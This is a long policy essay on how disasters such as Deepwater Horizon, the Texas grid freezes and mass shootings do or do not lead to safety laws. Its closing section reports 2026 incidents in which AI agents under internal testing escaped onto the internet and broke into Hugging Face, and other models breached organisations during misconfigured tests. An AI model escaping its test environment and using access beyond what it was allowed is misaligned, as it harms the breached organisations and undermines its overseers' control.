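The commission's model for an industry safety institute came from nuclear power. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and agreed to pay for it. INPO sets standards, inspects plants and lets its members compare their results, which embarrasses the owners of badly run plants. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, calls INPO "neither pure self-regulation nor traditional government regulation". After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear companies around the world copied much of this approach.

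Oil companies opened the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The Deepwater Horizon commission had wanted an independent body, but the companies housed the center within the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for them. One of the commissioners complained about this in NRDC's *Spill Commissioners Grade America's Ability to Prevent Another Oil Spill*, and the 2013 report card still found the center too close to the API.

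| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant | Voluntary, and many offshore companies don't belong |
| Inspection | Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it | Outside auditors check members' safety management systems, as federal rules already require |
| Sanctions | Chief executives see one another's grades, and INPO can take a complaint to a company's board | Little beyond the loss of membership |
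| Insurance | The industry's own insurer takes INPO's assessments into account | No comparable link |

The grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives plants matter partly because the government can close a plant. INPO had been dissatisfied with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this had little effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then took his criticism to the company's board, and its two top executives soon left. By then the company had to satisfy both INPO and the regulator before it could expect to reopen the plant.

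Nuclear companies also have unusually strong reasons to police one another. They expect another serious accident to threaten every plant in the country. In INPO's early years most of them were regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Oil companies, by contrast, compete for leases and have more secrets to protect. The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling restricted all of them because of one company's accident. That might have pushed them towards a stronger industry body, but the moratorium lasted only a few months.

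INPO has had failures too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor federal inspectors had noticed. The center does have some authority. The government approved it in 2015 to accredit the auditors whom the safety management rule requires companies to use, but it would lose that authority if the department repealed the requirement.

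The API has more influence over safety through its technical standards. The department writes many of them into its own rules, and in 2019 it relaxed parts of the well control rule to match the API's standard on blowout preventers. Using the API's standards saves the government from developing its own, but it also gives the industry a large part in deciding what the law requires.

### Whether substitutes take the pressure off Congress

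One common reason policy windows close is that legislators who would rather not vote on an issue can point to a new agency and new rules and say the problem has been dealt with. If this happened after Deepwater Horizon, it happened late. The Senate's spill bill stalled in August 2010 over unlimited liability, which no substitute for legislation had addressed, and the first new drilling rules came out in October. The substitutes may have made it easier for later Congresses to do nothing, but by then the House was controlled by a party that opposed most new drilling regulation anyway.

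The commission probably added to the pressure. It told Congress in detail what to pass, and its members kept shaming Congress for two years after their official role ended. But it reported a week after the unfinished bills had expired. An eight-month investigation will miss most policy windows unless legislators have a reason to wait for it.

Other cases count against the idea that a substitute always weakens support for a law. A Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act two months after the president issued an executive order on the same kind of pathogen research. Democrats reintroduced the mine safety bill in 2013 and 2015, though the regulator had already closed two of the main loopholes. The research bill has not reached a vote in the full House or Senate, and those later mine bills never did, so the substitutes may have made the bills seem less urgent without changing anyone's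 mind about them. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell whether this or ordinary opposition held the bills back.

### How much the substitutes achieved

By 2016 the Interior Department had done much of the technical work that a drilling law would have required. It had separate officials for leasing and safety, a detailed rule on blowout preventers and a requirement that companies manage risks systematically. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Congress Gets Low Grade from OSCA* (2013), the former commissioners credited the department with improving inspections and carrying out 15 per cent more of them on the Gulf Coast.

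In 2025 the department carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures. The number of inspections does not guarantee their quality, since inspectors at Upper Big Branch passed the missing roof supports four times.

The lack of another disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. The Gulf had two enormous blowouts in about 30 years, Ixtoc I in 1979 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010. Suppose that such accidents happen at random, once in 30 years on average, and that nothing had improved after 2010. The chance of getting through the next 16 years without one would still be

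e^(−16/30) ≈ 59%.

So a clean record since 2010 would be likely with or without the reforms. Smaller losses of well control are more common and would make a better test, but their number also depends on how many wells companies drill and how reliably they report problems.

A law would have mattered most by making the reorganisation harder to undo. The drilling bill that the House passed in 2010 would have abolished the Minerals Management Service and written the separation of leasing from safety into law. Burgum would then have needed a new act of Congress to merge the bureaus, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, instead of an order he could sign himself. The bill would not have stopped the department from losing a third of its offshore staff, because even the strictest safety law depends on Congress and the president to fund inspectors. The fee that the commission wanted drilling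 companies to pay would have made that funding less dependent on each year's budget.

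## When recommendations are not enforced: Texas power failures from 1989 to 2021

In December 1989, cold weather led to the first system-wide rolling blackouts on the Texas grid. The next year the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates electricity in the state, advised power companies on how to keep their plants running in a hard freeze. The advice wasn't binding, and over the years companies stopped following it. Plants froze again in February 2011 and February 2021. The 2021 freeze, Winter Storm Uri, left millions without power, some for days, and killed at least 246 people. That June, Texas made winter protection compulsory.

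Federal officials turned much of their engineers' advice into binding rules within six years of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but Texas took three decades to do the same with advice on insulation and heaters.

### Three freezes

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies most of the state, but it owns no power plants. If the plants can't meet demand, ERCOT orders local utilities to cut power to some customers, because too large a shortfall could bring down the whole grid.

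King, Rhodes and colleagues compared the three freezes in *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (2021), a University of Texas study partly funded by the utility commission. The *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) had already compared the first two. It came from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid. The table combines figures from both studies with the official death toll.

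| | December 1989 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature in Dallas | −1°F | 13°F | −2°F |
| Generating units that failed or lost output | 86 | 193 to 225 | About 585 |
| Most capacity offline, including planned maintenance | About 13,000 MW | About 27,200 MW | About 52,000 MW |
| Largest power cut ordered | 1,710 MW | About 4,900 MW | 20,000 MW |
| Cut as a share of peak demand | 4% | 8% | 26% |
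| Time under ordered cuts | About 6 hours | About 7 hours | Nearly three days |
| Customers cut off | Not recorded | 3.2 million | About 4.5 million |
| Deaths | None known from the outages | None known from the outages | 246 in the official count for the storm |

The 2021 outages were much worse than the earlier ones, even though Austin had been just as cold in 1989 and Houston six degrees colder. By 2021 the state used about twice as much electricity as in 1989, and the cold lasted longer. Customer counts also don't show how long the outages lasted. In 2011 utilities rotated the cuts, so most households lost power only briefly. In 2021 they had to cut so much power that they often couldn't rotate, and some people had no heat for four days.

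The 2021 blackouts could have been far worse. American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, which drops when plants can't keep up with demand. Early on 15 February it dropped so low that ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to raise it before about 17,000 MW of plants would disconnect automatically, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). They took more than four minutes. Some of the units ERCOT would have needed to restart the grid after a total blackout were also out of action.

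### How many people died

The official toll of 246 covers deaths between 11 February and 4 June 2021, including people who died later of their injuries (The Texas Tribune, 2022). The state health department identified these deaths partly by searching death certificates for mentions of the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). It counted only deaths that a medical certifier had connected with the storm, a method that easily misses someone whose heart failed in an unheated house.

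Another method, used by BuzzFeed News (2021), is to compare deaths from all causes with the number expected in a normal year. BuzzFeed published its data and code. Its best estimate was 702 extra deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978, according to KUT (2021). Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed, later separated out deaths from COVID-19 and estimated 814 extra deaths. He called that figure "very, very preliminary" when he presented it to Democratic legislators (KUT, 2022).

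Karlinsky found no similar excess in neighbouring states where the weather was bad but the power stayed on, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). He took this as evidence that the outages, not the cold itself, caused most of the deaths. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* supports him on a smaller scale. Of the 1,174 Texas nursing homes in that study, 231 reported losing power or water, and their residents died at a slightly higher rate than residents elsewhere. The true toll is probably several hundred above the official one, but the exact number is unknown.

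### The same faults again

A power plant measures pressure through narrow tubes filled with water. If the water freezes, the controls get false readings and may shut the unit down. Electric heating cable, insulation and windbreaks usually prevent this. Frozen instruments accounted for 69 per cent of the capacity lost in 1989 and 47 per cent in 2011, when they were still the largest single problem. Forty-three of the units that failed in 1989 were still in service in 2011, and 26 of them failed again.

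FERC and NERC concluded in 2011 that the 1989 advice had lapsed because nobody had to follow it. No state, regional or national standard directly required plants to prepare for winter. FERC and NERC recommended inspecting heaters and insulation every year, and asked states to consider laws requiring winter plans and penalising companies without them. FERC (2011) argued for these measures again in a letter that November.

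Texas had already passed a law in June 2011. According to KVUE, Glenn Hegar, then a state senator, wrote it to require power companies to file winter plans with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which would review them and recommend improvements. The commission sent legislators its *Report on Extreme Weather Preparedness Best Practices* (2012), which a consultant had written. King and colleagues found that this was the only report the commission filed under the law. They couldn't establish whether companies had adopted its recommendations or whether the commission had asked.

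Nine years later, 26 generating units in ERCOT's area, or 7 per cent, had no winter plan. Across Texas and the neighbouring grids, 81 per cent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures that the owners had said their units could withstand, so having a plan was weak evidence that a plant was ready.

Only 96 of the 585 generating units that failed in 2021 had also failed in 2011, and eight of those had failed in 1989 as well. Many of the 585 were built after 1989, so owners were still building plants that couldn't withstand the kind of freeze the state had already experienced.

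ERCOT did follow one of the 2011 recommendations, but it proved too modest. FERC and NERC had told grid planners to test their winter forecasts against the conditions of 2011, a less demanding test than the 1989 freeze would have been. ERCOT's most extreme scenario for the winter of 2020–21 used those 2011 conditions and underestimated demand by about 9,600 MW.

### Why companies did not prepare

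BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported during the storm that ERCOT could ask companies to protect their plants but couldn't force them to. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said companies had little incentive to make investments they might never recoup. ERCOT's representatives replied that plant owners already had a financial incentive, since a plant that keeps running in a freeze can sell its power at very high prices.

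The size of that incentive depends on the freeze an owner expects. ERCOT's market pays mainly for electricity sold, whereas some other grids also pay owners to keep capacity available. In an invented example, winter protection raises a 100 MW plant's chance of running through a freeze from 50 to 90 per cent, and a freeze comes once in ten years. If the price stays at the 2011 cap of $3,000 per megawatt-hour for eight hours, protection earns the owner on average

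1/10 × 40% × 100 MW × 8 hours × $3,000 = $96,000 a year,

before fuel costs. With three days at the 2021 cap of $9,000, the same sum comes to about $2.6 million. Owners who prepared for another 2011 would have spent far too little for 2021. Neither figure includes what a blackout costs everyone else, which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put at $80 billion to $130 billion for the Texas economy in 2021.

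Cost is only part of the reason the recommendations were not followed. After 1989 the utilities reported that their corrections would cost less than $3 million in total, so some of the work was cheap enough to pay for itself even at 2011 prices. But someone has to check the heaters and insulation every autumn, which is easy to neglect after several mild winters.

Texas utilities long avoided selling power across state lines, which kept their grid, ERCOT, outside most federal regulation. This isolation made the 2021 blackouts worse because ERCOT can import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. MISO, the neighbouring grid to the east, was importing nearly 13,000 MW at one point on 15 February. At their worst points, MISO and SPP, the grid to the north, had to cut a combined 3,418 MW of demand, about a sixth of what ERCOT cut.

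Federal regulation might not have made the plants better prepared, though. NERC's reliability standards already applied in Texas, but none required winter protection. In SPP, which is fully under federal jurisdiction, 15 per cent of units had no winter plan, about twice ERCOT's share.

Authority within Texas was also divided between the utility commission, which regulates electricity, and the Railroad Commission, which despite its name regulates oil and gas. "The Blind Eye Blizzard," in *The Flaw*, blames regulatory capture, meaning that the regulators served the companies they oversaw. The repeated failures are consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that neither agency was accountable for the connection between gas and power. FERC and NERC examined that connection in 2011 but made no specific recommendations about it.

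### How gas and power failures compound

Natural gas comes out of a well with some water, which can freeze and block the flow. Icy roads can also keep trucks from emptying the wastewater tanks, and a full tank shuts the well down automatically. With less gas coming in, pressure drops in processing plants and pipelines. Many power plants buy gas on contracts that let suppliers cut them off first when heating demand is high.

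The resulting loss of power plants may force ERCOT to order blackouts. If a utility cuts power to electric pumps or compressors in the gas fields, even less gas reaches the power plants. FERC and NERC found in 2011 that utilities generally hadn't listed such sites as critical, and that power cuts had contributed to more than a quarter of the production lost in two major Texas gas basins.

In 2021, King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the fuel supply chain for power plants had signed up for an ERCOT programme in which customers agree to lose power in an emergency. Gas was already running short before the blackouts began, so the cold started the shortage and the power cuts made it worse. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half the January average.

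Gas companies also had less to lose than power companies. Gas prices at Texas trading hubs rose from well under $10 per million British thermal units to more than $400, and companies that could still deliver gas made large profits. The pipeline company Energy Transfer expected to gain $2.4 billion.

### Wind or gas

During the blackouts, Governor Greg Abbott blamed wind and solar power on national television, while defenders of renewable energy blamed gas. King and colleagues' figures settle most of the argument, provided readers understand how they measure wind. A wind farm's rated capacity is what it could produce in ideal wind, which is rare. The wind and solar figures in this table instead estimate what the weather would have allowed those plants to produce.

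| Source | Offline at noon, 14 February | Offline at noon, 15 February | Share on 15 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 12,000 MW | 25,000 MW | 69% |
| Wind | 9,070 MW | 5,020 MW | 14% |
| Coal | 1,500 MW | 4,500 MW | 12% |
| Nuclear | 0 MW | 1,300 MW | 4% |
| Solar | 108 MW | 545 MW | 1% |

ERCOT began the cuts between these two readings, at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Over those 24 hours the loss from gas plants more than doubled, while the loss from wind shrank because the wind was weaker and the offline turbines would have produced less. If wind and solar are measured by rated capacity instead, wind's share of the loss on 15 February rises to 36 per cent, still below gas at 50 per cent. By that measure, more wind than gas was offline the day before, which may be why it seemed plausible to blame frozen turbines.

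Most gas plant failures had causes other than a gas shortage. Across all types of plant, fuel shortages took out 6,700 MW at their peak, while weather damage took out about 30,000 MW. Protecting every gas well in Texas would have helped, but it would not have prevented the blackouts.

The dispute over which type of power plant to blame didn't block legislation, because every type had failed and legislators could require winter protection for all of them. The argument over COVID-19's origin, by contrast, may have blocked legislation.

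### The rules that followed

The legislature changed how the state governs ERCOT and required winter protection for critical energy infrastructure, according to the Texas House Research Organization. The main law, Senate Bill 3, allows fines of up to $1 million a day. In October 2021 the utility commission ordered plants to fix whatever had failed that February and to adopt the best practices from its 2012 report by December. It later set temperature standards for each part of the state.

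ERCOT also began inspecting plants. Its first inspections found problems at 10 generation sites and possible deficiencies at six substations, according to FOX 4's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*. ERCOT has inspected hundreds of sites every winter since. Under the 2011 law, by contrast, companies only had to file paperwork, which the commission rarely examined.

The gas rules came later and cover less. Among gas facilities, Senate Bill 3 covers only those that the Railroad Commission considers critical and that appear on a state map of the electricity supply chain. The commission's first draft would have let companies opt out by filing a form and paying $150. Legislators objected, and the final version narrowed the exemption but still left out the smallest wells. The commission didn't adopt its winter protection rule until August 2022, so gas companies went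 through the first winter after Uri without one. Former utility commissioners had warned in the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Never Again* that the new laws left work to do throughout the system, from gas production to the customer.

Federal regulators had also given up on voluntary advice. In 2021 FERC and NERC recommended mandatory standards that would make owners protect critical equipment, train staff and correct the cause of any freeze-related failure. They also said owners should be able to recover the cost. Operators were to protect their critical equipment by November 2023, according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021). A standard requiring winter plans took effect in April 2023, but the main one on protecting equipment didn't apply until October 2024. Both standards bind power plants in Texas but don't cover gas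 wells or pipelines, because NERC has no authority over them.

### Later storms

ERCOT has not ordered rolling blackouts since 2021, despite severe cold in December 2022, January 2024, February 2025 and January 2026, though ice and wind still brought down local power lines. Utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas did have to cut off customers in the December 2022 storm.

All of these storms were milder or shorter than Uri, so they did not fully test the new rules. Texas had freezes as cold as Uri only twice in the 32 years from 1989 to 2021, so five winters without another is not surprising.

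Mild weather can't be the only reason the grid has met winter demand since 2021. ERCOT estimates that demand in 2021 would have reached about 76,800 MW if it hadn't cut off any customers. The grid supplied more than 78,000 MW in January 2024 and more than 80,000 MW in February 2025. Some of that power came from new supply. Texas had very few large batteries in 2021 and more than 10,000 MW by 2025. They are useful for an hour or two around a cold sunrise, when demand peaks and solar panels produce nothing. They would help much less in a three-day freeze, when there might be little spare power to recharge them.

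The best evidence on whether the rules work would come from comparing how often the same plants failed at the same temperatures before and after 2021. Without that comparison, the record suggests that Texas is better prepared for an ordinary cold snap, but there is little evidence on whether it is better prepared for a repeat of Uri.

### What the third failure changed

Republicans controlled the Texas legislature and the governor's office in both 2011 and 2021. Both storms also came in February, during the five months every two years when the legislature meets in regular session. Party control and timing therefore can't explain why one storm led to a filing requirement and the other to inspections and large fines. (They may explain why 1989 led to no law. That freeze came in December, and the next regular session was more than a year away.)

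The obvious difference is that hundreds of people died in 2021. Since the third failure was also by far the worst, nobody can tell whether a first failure on that scale would have had the same effect. The 2011 blackouts may even have been reassuring. FERC and NERC praised ERCOT for acting quickly to prevent a wider collapse, most customers soon had their power back, and no one was known to have died because of the blackouts.

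The earlier failures did help the legislature act quickly after Uri. The utility commission could issue binding rules within eight months of the storm because it already had a list of best practices from 2012. The failure of Hegar's law had also shown that collecting plans was not enough. And after two earlier freezes, plant owners could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable, even if few had expected a storm as bad as Uri.

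Before 2021, no Texas agency had written a winter rule for gas producers. Their wells had frozen in every severe cold spell for decades, but the shortages had seldom reached many customers. Gas producers received weaker rules than power plants did, and received them later, although frozen wells had helped shut down the plants.

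## What studies of many disasters show

The Texas blackouts alone can't show whether repeated failures or a high death toll did more to change the law. Researchers who compare many disasters can sometimes separate such influences, though they know less about each case. *From crisis to reform* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) notes that most leading theories of policymaking treat crises as a cause of reform, but that the evidence doesn't confirm this. A crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, though it often comes before one.

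### Organised advocates and visible harm

Birkland's 1997 book compared four types of disaster, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. Visible damage helped to set the Exxon Valdez apart from Three Mile Island. Earthquakes and hurricanes also do plenty of visible damage, but they lack organised advocates. Few people outside the professions that deal with disasters campaign about earthquakes and hurricanes between events, whereas environmental groups are ready to use an oil spill.

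Birkland's second comparison, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), kept earthquakes and hurricanes and added aviation security and homeland security. He looked for changes in how people understood a problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. For the two natural hazards, he checked whether *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 discussed policy or only facts such as wind speed. He concluded that awareness leads to policy only under certain conditions, including media attention, a problem that matters to much of the public, organised advocates and existing policy ideas.

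Birkland lists 15 laws on natural disasters that Congress passed between 1950 and 2004. Many dealt with relief or insurance, and few did much for mitigation, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the government's spending on its main mitigation programme was less than 2 per cent of its spending on general disaster relief. Communities could get money from the programme only after they had suffered a disaster.

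Elections may help explain this imbalance. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending but on average do not respond to preparedness spending. Yet a 2005 study that Birkland cites estimated that every dollar spent on mitigation yields four dollars in benefits.

A law passed after one kind of disaster can also leave people less safe from another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, although emergency crews had responded reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon. Birkland argues that the agency's new focus on terrorism weakened its work on natural disasters before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. He accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a stronger agency.

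These comparisons cover only a few types of disaster, which differ in many ways. An oil spill has organised opponents and a company to regulate, while an earthquake has neither, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more.

### Competing news and disaster relief

Worse disasters get more news coverage and also give governments more reason to act, so a link between coverage and action doesn't prove that coverage causes action. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this by comparing disasters that happened when there was a lot of other news with those that happened when there was little.

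In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, and its victims got relief.

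Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this happened generally, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The networks' evening news covered about 10 per cent of them, and the US foreign disaster office sent relief to 19 per cent. The researchers measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games were on and by how many minutes the networks gave their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. Neither measure should be related to how badly a foreign disaster hurt people.

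When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief fell by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by 5 points and the chance of relief by 6. If competing news affects relief only by crowding out coverage, the researchers estimated, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 points for a disaster on the edge of being newsworthy. The standard error was 25 points, so the true figure could be much lower. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the largest get relief with or without coverage and many small ones never get it.

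Events such as the Olympics might also distract officials directly. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had caused political disputes, and the effect on relief was just as strong.

This is good evidence that attention itself changes what a government does, at least when the decision is easy. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without asking Congress. A safety bill has to get through months of votes, so extra airtime may help it much less.

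Attention also depends on the type of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of news coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage rose strongly with the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Some slow disasters do get attention, as COVID-19 did.

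### Contests over blame

Once people are paying attention to a disaster, they argue about what it means. In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe these arguments as "framing contests", in which officials and their critics try to escape blame and promote policies they already favour.

Explanations of a crisis range from blaming outside forces to blaming the system itself. Politicians who blame the weather, a foreign power or another agency stress how little they could have foreseen or controlled. Critics who present the crisis as a symptom of deeper faults imply that the system needs reform. Massey Energy's claim that a sudden flood of natural gas caused the Upper Big Branch explosion is close to the first kind of explanation. The rogue-operator account includes human fault but has much the same effect, because it treats the disaster as an isolated case.

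Boin and 't Hart say it is hard to predict which account will win. That limits how much framing can explain. If a researcher judges which account won by whether reform followed, framing will seem to explain every outcome. A fair test would have to record which account was ahead before legislators voted.

### Whether worse disasters bring more reform

The broadest test of whether disasters lead to reform found no sign that they do. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues studied 85 countries that had reported their progress under a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its score for 2011–2015, and checked whether scores rose more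 in countries that had suffered more disasters, deaths or losses in the earlier period than their long-term average.

About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those hit harder than usual improved no more than the rest. The correlation between how far disasters exceeded a country's usual level and how much its score rose was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan are both wealthy and had both suffered disasters well above their usual level, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

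Self-reported scores are a weak measure of policy. After a bad flood, an honest government might even lower its score because officials discovered that their warning system was worse than they had thought. The researchers allowed for differences in starting scores and checked two countries' records in more detail, but neither step removes this problem. The study also covers only natural hazards, most of which have no operator whose conduct a law could change. It casts more doubt on the idea that disasters automatically improve policy than on the idea that some industrial accidents lead to safety laws. Luca and colleagues did find that American states introduced more gun bills after mass shootings.

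### Why lists of laws or failures mislead

*Policy Shock* (2017) contains ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. These cases suited their question of how regulation changes after a crisis, but the book can't show how often it changes. Balleisen and colleagues name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change.

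In a hypothetical example, a country has 100 serious disasters and passes a safety law after 20 of them, or 20 per cent. Someone who studies only the laws will find a disaster behind each one and may think disasters usually bring reform. That person cannot work out the 20 per cent rate, and neither can someone who studies only the 80 disasters that no law followed.

The same mistake affects claims about what makes reform more likely. Suppose that 15 of the 20 successes had a bill ready beforehand. How strongly this supports having one depends on what share of the failures also had a bill ready.

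| Failures that also had a bill ready | Chance of a law with a bill ready | Chance of a law without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 80 | 15 in 35, or 43% | 5 in 65, or 8% |
| 60 of 80 | 15 in 75, or 20% | 5 in 25, or 20% |

A ready bill makes a law about five times as likely in the first row but makes no difference in the second. Someone who studied only the successes would see 15 out of 20 in both rows.

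In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a talk based on the *Policy Shock* project, Balleisen (2014) listed conditions that separate significant change from cosmetic change. They include severe harm with clear villains and victims, earlier reforms that opponents had blocked, and several crises in a row. The Upper Big Branch mine disaster had a villain in Don Blankenship, 29 victims and a run of mine disasters before it, but Congress passed no law. One exception doesn't disprove the list, but it shows why researchers who draw conclusions from cases of change need to check the failures too.

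Studies can avoid this problem by choosing disasters by a rule that ignores what happened afterwards. Eisensee and Strömberg used a database that includes any event that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Nohrstedt's team used the same database. A list drawn from memory or old headlines would favour volcanoes over droughts, and probably also disasters that became famous for changing the law.

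Researchers also need a comparison group, because some laws pass without a disaster. Balleisen and colleagues cite the American acid rain programme of 1990.

### Delayed effects

Researchers must also decide how long to wait before concluding that a disaster failed to produce reform. Balleisen says regulatory change often takes a decade or more, because people need time to understand the causes and then write and carry out new policies. The 1977 law that set up the federal earthquake programme responded partly to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and San Fernando, California, in 1971. Someone who looked only at the two years after each earthquake, as Birkland did when he studied attention, would have concluded that neither led to reform.

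Waiting longer creates the opposite error. Suppose that a country has a 3 per cent chance of passing a given safety law in any year, disaster or not. The chance that it passes within two years is about 6 per cent, but within ten years it is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

About a quarter of disasters would appear to have produced a law within a decade even if disasters had no effect on lawmaking. Later disasters also make it harder to tell which one led to a reform. Texas acted within months of the 2021 freeze, but its regulators relied on recommendations made after the 2011 freeze.

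Judgments about whether a disaster led to reform can also change more than once. In 2014 Balleisen tentatively classified Deepwater Horizon as "limited/cosmetic change?" Two years later the Interior Department finished its main drilling rule, which would have justified a better rating. In 2026 the department merged the safety and leasing agencies it had separated after the spill.

### The six cases compared

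Reform failed, stalled or came late in all six of these American cases, so they can't show how often disasters lead to reform. They are still useful for testing claims about what it takes for a disaster to change the law.

| Case | Deaths | Cause | Bill at hand | Party division | Substitute | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Over 7 million worldwide | Disputed | Main bill introduced in 2024 | Sharp over the origin, slight in committee | Executive order and funding policies | No general statute; a new president could drop the policy |
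| Upper Big Branch, 2010 | 29 | Clear | Drafted within months | Sharp | Agency regulations | No statute; 2013 rule on repeated violations still in force |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | Clear after investigation | Drafted within months | Sharp over liability, slight over well standards | Commission, reorganisation, agency rules and industry body | No drilling safety statute; most rules survive, but the agencies have merged |
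| Mass shootings | 26 at Sandy Hook, 21 in Uvalde | Clear, but the remedy is disputed | Several, often in conflict | Sharp | Bump-stock rule after Las Vegas | No law in 2013; a narrow one in 2022, with its gun provisions in force |
| Uber crash, 2018 | 1 | Clear after investigation | Two, written for another purpose | Moderate | Order to report crashes | No federal statute; order loosened in 2025 |
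| Texas blackouts, 2021 | 246 in the official count | Clear | No bill, but a list of best practices | Slight | Voluntary advice after the 1989 freeze | Binding winter rules, not yet tested by a similar freeze |

The death toll is a poor guide to what Congress does. The Exxon Valdez grounding killed no one but led to a major statute, while COVID-19 killed millions without leading to a general law on risky pathogen research. Three mine accidents that killed 19 people in 2006 led to a law, but the one that killed 29 in 2010 did not. Wiener (2014), another *Policy Shock* editor, suggests that people judge a disaster against the level of risk they are used to, so an accident can cause more scandal in a safer society. That might help explain why a single death in Tempe drew so much attention.

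Substitutes for legislation are too common to explain why some disasters produce laws and others don't. The executive branch acted without Congress in all five federal cases, and Texas issued voluntary advice after its first freeze. Party division is also common, but the automated vehicle bill failed even though a Senate committee had approved it unanimously.

The clearest pattern is that statutes and formal regulations have held up better than reforms a president or department head could make alone. Those reforms were usually easy to undo, and both the 2024 pathogen policy and the separate offshore safety bureau were undone. Birkland partly blames the same weakness for the end of Project Impact, a federal disaster mitigation programme that had no mandate from Congress. Members who tried to restore $25 million for it lost. Statutes and regulations are not completely safe, since the Supreme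 Court struck down the bump-stock rule and the Interior Department has revised its drilling rule several times.

Other explanations rest on one or two cases. COVID-19 is the only case that involved a lasting dispute over the cause, and even then senators from both parties backed a bill in committee. The Uber crash is the only one where a finished bill didn't fit the accident. Only Texas and the Exxon Valdez provide evidence that doing technical work in advance helps.

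The idea that repeated disasters make reform more likely has somewhat more support, since clusters of accidents or attacks preceded the Oil Pollution Act, the 2006 mine safety law and the 2022 gun law. But repetition clearly doesn't guarantee reform. Coal mining also had several disasters in the decade before Upper Big Branch, and the United States had many mass shootings between 2013 and 2022 without passing a significant federal gun law.

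## What the AI incidents of 2026 have produced so far

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a program that works through a task without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing these agents internally when they got out onto the open internet. Members of Congress introduced or announced at least half a dozen bills over the following months, but Congress had passed none by early December.

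### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own agents had carried it out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic, a rival AI company, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

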